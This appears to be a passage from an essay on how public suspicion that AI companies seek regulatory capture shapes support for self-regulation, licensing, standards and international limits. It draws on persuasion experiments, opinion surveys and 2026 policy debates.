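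Eight days before the survey began, Dario Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Many people who thought the companies' proposals were self-serving therefore supported something close to what one company had just proposed. But Verasight asked about the rules before it asked about motives, and it did not say who wanted the rules. Respondents might have answered differently if it had.

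### Experiments on who is speaking

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested how a source's credibility affects persuasion by giving students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, which argued that a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible, was attributed to either Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, a net 23 per cent of readers moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source, compared with 7 per cent when they did not. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because people remembered the argument better than its source. If AI warnings work the same way, suspicion might reduce their effect most in the first few days.

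Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined a more specific cause of distrust in 1978. Participants read a speech in which a politician attacked a company for polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when the politician had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters than when the politician was an environmentalist addressing other environmentalists. People gave more credit to speakers whose background or audience gave them a reason not to say what they said.

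The three psychologists distinguished two kinds of suspicion. Listeners may suspect that a speaker has a one-sided view of the facts because of their background, or that the speaker knows the facts and is hiding them. Dave Karpf's complaint that AI safety researchers have talked one another into extreme conclusions is an example of the first kind, and the charge that warnings are marketing is an example of the second.

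AI executives who ask for regulation should be unusually persuasive if they seem to be arguing against their own interest. The charge of regulatory capture removes that advantage by giving listeners a selfish reason for the request. In Verasight's survey, nearly two-thirds of people with an opinion about the companies' proposals thought the proposals mainly served the companies. Most of that group presumably would not see a company's support for a rule as a sacrifice.

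Voters can also use an industry's position as a shortcut when deciding how to vote. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing insurance propositions. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters and found that those who knew little about the propositions, but knew where the insurance industry stood, voted much like well-informed people. Insurers spent more than $60 million on the campaign, yet the only proposition that passed was a strict one they opposed. In this case, suspicion may have reduced support for the industry's own proposals without reducing support for regulation in general.

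Endorsements from political parties can work in a similar way. *What shapes public support for climate change mitigation policies?* (Rinscheid, Pianta and Weber, 2021) reports choice experiments with 1,520 Americans. When parties endorsed a climate policy, people's trust in those parties influenced whether they supported it.

The closest large experiment on AI rules is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms were developing it, and whether it was national or international. Because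 the variation was random, differences in how often people chose a proposal show the effect of these features.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They were only about 3 points more likely to choose one if government was developing it instead of technology firms. Since the effects were close to additive, a safety rule developed by firms would still beat an innovation rule developed by government by about 9 points. Even the less popular options had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

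The penalty for company involvement also varied by country and topic. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. On AI at work, respondents overall had no clear preference. About two in five respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were similar, if anything slightly stronger, among those who passed.

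This is good evidence that company authorship slightly reduces support for a safety rule in the abstract. It is weaker evidence about a bill from Anthropic or OpenAI, because "technology firms" could mean any firm and people weren't reminded that the firms might profit.

Verasight tested the effect of naming a sponsor, though the sponsor was a critic of the companies. Half of its respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 69 per cent without the name and 64 per cent with it. With about 845 people in each half, that gap could just about be due to chance. Support fell further among Republicans, from 59 to 48 per cent, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). A disliked sponsor can evidently reduce support for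 a proposal somewhat among opponents, but nearly half of Republicans still backed a radical plan with Sanders's name on it.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people are told that an AI company supports a rule, or what the company stands to gain from it, and are then asked whether they support the rule themselves. It would be fairly easy to run one by describing the same licensing bill to three random groups. The first would learn nothing about the bill's supporters, the second would learn that Anthropic supports it, and the third would also learn that Anthropic might face less competition as a result. Researchers would need roughly 900 people in each group to reliably detect a fall in support from 86 to 81 per cent. They could tell a fourth group that Anthropic supports the bill even though it would cost the company money, to test whether the advantage that Eagly and her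 colleagues found still holds at the current level of distrust.

### Which proposals suspicion should hurt

Suspicion of a company should reduce support for a proposal most when the proposal requires people to trust that company. The table applies this to four kinds of AI rule.

| Kind of proposal | Whom supporters need to trust | Likely effect of suspicion of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The companies | Lowers support |
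| Standards that the companies design | The companies and the evaluators they accept | Lowers support unless outsiders control the tests |
| Government licensing | Officials | Raises support, except among people who expect capture |
| International limits | Governments, including rival ones | Small |

Self-regulation was already unpopular in 2023, when 82 per cent of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. *California AI Compass* found that 70 per cent of Californians wanted strong, enforceable laws. It also found that 59 per cent of Californians, and 55 per cent of the state's Republicans, expected corporations and a very small elite to be the real winners from AI, which gives them little reason to accept promises of self-regulation in place of laws.

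Suspicion may even protect support for AI laws, because voluntary measures by companies can reduce demand for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A voluntary AI safety agreement would therefore be most likely to weaken support for a law if people believed that all the leading companies were taking part and would keep their word, which a distrustful public is less likely to believe.

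*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) examined practices such as selling cage-free eggs and found that when companies adopted a practice voluntarily, support for a law requiring it could instead increase, depending on people's politics. A company that takes in embedded evaluators might convince the public that the problem is under control, or that it is serious enough to need a law.

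Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a scheme that falls between self-regulation and law. According to Fortune (2026), the leading AI companies would pay for a new standards body, whose board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would test frontier models and work with the government on national security. It would be based on FINRA, which American brokers fund and which polices them under a federal agency's supervision. People who distrust AI companies would probably object first to the companies funding the body. Compulsory fees and a board that the companies could not choose would answer much of that objection.

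People may also prefer a stricter rule to a company's version of it. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute gave California voters arguments for and against weakening SB 1047, mainly through changes proposed by Anthropic, a safety-minded company. The institute's *Poll* reports that 55 per cent wanted to keep the bill as it was, while 23 per cent wanted to make it less strict. The institute supported the stricter version, and its choice of arguments could have affected the result.

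A company's support for a rule need not be a problem if the rule puts someone outside the company in charge. In a July 2026 poll sponsored by Anthropic, 75 per cent of Massachusetts voters supported a bill that would require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and hire third-party auditors (GBH (2026)). The result would be more useful to legislators if a group with no stake in the bill repeated the poll and told half of the respondents that Anthropic supported the bill.

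Government licensing appeals to people who want someone other than the companies to decide. In another AI Policy Institute poll, in January 2025, 73 per cent of Americans supported mandatory safety measures and a government board's approval before a company could deploy an advanced model. However, people who worry about regulatory capture fear licensing more than any other measure. Suspicion of OpenAI can therefore lead people to support a licence because it restrains the company or to oppose it because it might protect the company.

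Campaigners for regulation can make use of the first reaction. *UK Compass*, a British survey, tested several ways of presenting AI regulation. Only one, describing it as reining in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Green Party and the right-wing Reform UK. People can accept that argument without believing the billionaires' warnings. It might also lead to different laws, because taxes and competition policy would limit billionaires' power more directly than testing AI for biological weapons risks would.

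Suspicion should hurt proposals that benefit the companies. Emanuele Colonnelli and two colleagues tested this with corporate bailouts in *Selfish Corporations* (2021). Prompting Americans to think about how companies behave in society reduced their support for bailouts, and messages that praised companies' behaviour could backfire by drawing attention to the subject. An antitrust exemption, which AI companies might need to agree on a slowdown, is also a favour to large companies, as is federal preemption of state laws. In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 57 per cent opposed using a defence bill to block state AI laws and 19 per cent supported it.

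International limits depend less on what people think of Altman or Amodei. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents across the seven countries preferred international to national rules by about 3 points, mostly for AI in war. But Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The last step of Amodei's plan depends most on these two countries, and mistrust between them is probably a bigger obstacle to it than mistrust of companies.

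### How suspicion affected the pacing proposals

Distrust seems to have had more influence in Washington and in business than among the public. Three days after Amodei published his September essay on pacing, Olson wrote that most people agreed the AI industry needed oversight but that a lack of trust made swift action unlikely. He considered the four companies' agreement a large step towards regulation, but wrote that hopes of acting on it quickly had "shattered as critics spoke up". He also cited Meta's "largely toothless" Oversight Board as a warning about self-regulation in technology.

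Amodei's plan was particularly vulnerable to distrust because it depended on rivals and officials accepting evaluators with ties to Anthropic, and on governments letting competitors coordinate. A law requiring a federal agency to run safety tests would have needed less trust in the companies. Officials who alleged regulatory capture could therefore raise practical objections to this plan that would not apply to every AI rule.

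By the end of September, Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled, which fits Olson's forecast. But the delay had other possible causes. An election was approaching, Congress was divided over state laws, and Trump opposed a slowdown. Congress had also failed to pass a broad AI safety law after the warnings of 2023. Records of the Senate negotiations would help establish how much distrust mattered, especially if they showed that senators had refused provisions because Anthropic or OpenAI wanted them.

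State legislatures seem willing to pass AI rules that suit the industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored the industry's existing practices had become law. If suspicion of the companies had decided the outcome, the modest bills should have done worse. The pattern fits industry influence better, although legislators may also have thought that tested practices made safer laws.

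Trump's objections were only partly about the companies. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Calling them a hoax implies that somebody is deceiving the public, but it mainly denies that the danger is real. His main argument against a slowdown was that China would gain an advantage, Fortune noted. He could have opposed a slowdown for that reason even if he had trusted Amodei completely.

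He then became more willing to admit the risks, but did not accept strict rules. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Nothing in these remarks suggests that his trust in the companies had changed.

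The charge that AI companies are seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules written for their own benefit, can support either stricter rules written without them or no rules at all. Most of the public prefers stricter rules. David Sacks prefers to rely on product liability and the companies' own restraint, and in late September the White House settled for a voluntary pact. That is an odd result for people who distrust the companies, because a voluntary pact depends more on the companies' honesty than a law would.

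### Distrust of government

Some people doubt that any government could regulate AI well, whoever proposed the rules. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, only 14 per cent of Britons were confident that current and future governments could regulate AI effectively. Slightly more, 18 per cent, thought technology companies would develop it responsibly.

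Americans have little faith in either the government or the companies on AI, but more of them choose the government when asked which should decide. Verasight found that 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety, 15 per cent wanted the companies to have it, and 35 per cent were unsure. Support for the government was almost the same among Democrats (53 per cent) and Republicans (52 per cent). The preference was weaker when Verasight named the two sides in the June dispute over Anthropic's models. Thirty per cent trusted the US government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more, and 56 per cent did not know enough to say.

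Low trust in government or technology firms doesn't seem to stop people from wanting AI regulated. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, neither kind of trust predicted whether people thought AI needed regulating. But people who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for rules developed by government rather than firms.

One response is to have state and local governments regulate AI instead of Congress. In a May 2025 poll of likely voters by Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that works on children and technology, 53 per cent trusted state and local leaders more than members of Congress to regulate AI appropriately. A federal law that overrides state rules would take power from the regulators these respondents trust more, even if its safety standards were good.

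Experts might also help if they really are independent. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans trusted several sources for guidance on AI safety, including university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, though one in five respondents trusted nobody. People who knew less about AI were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance.
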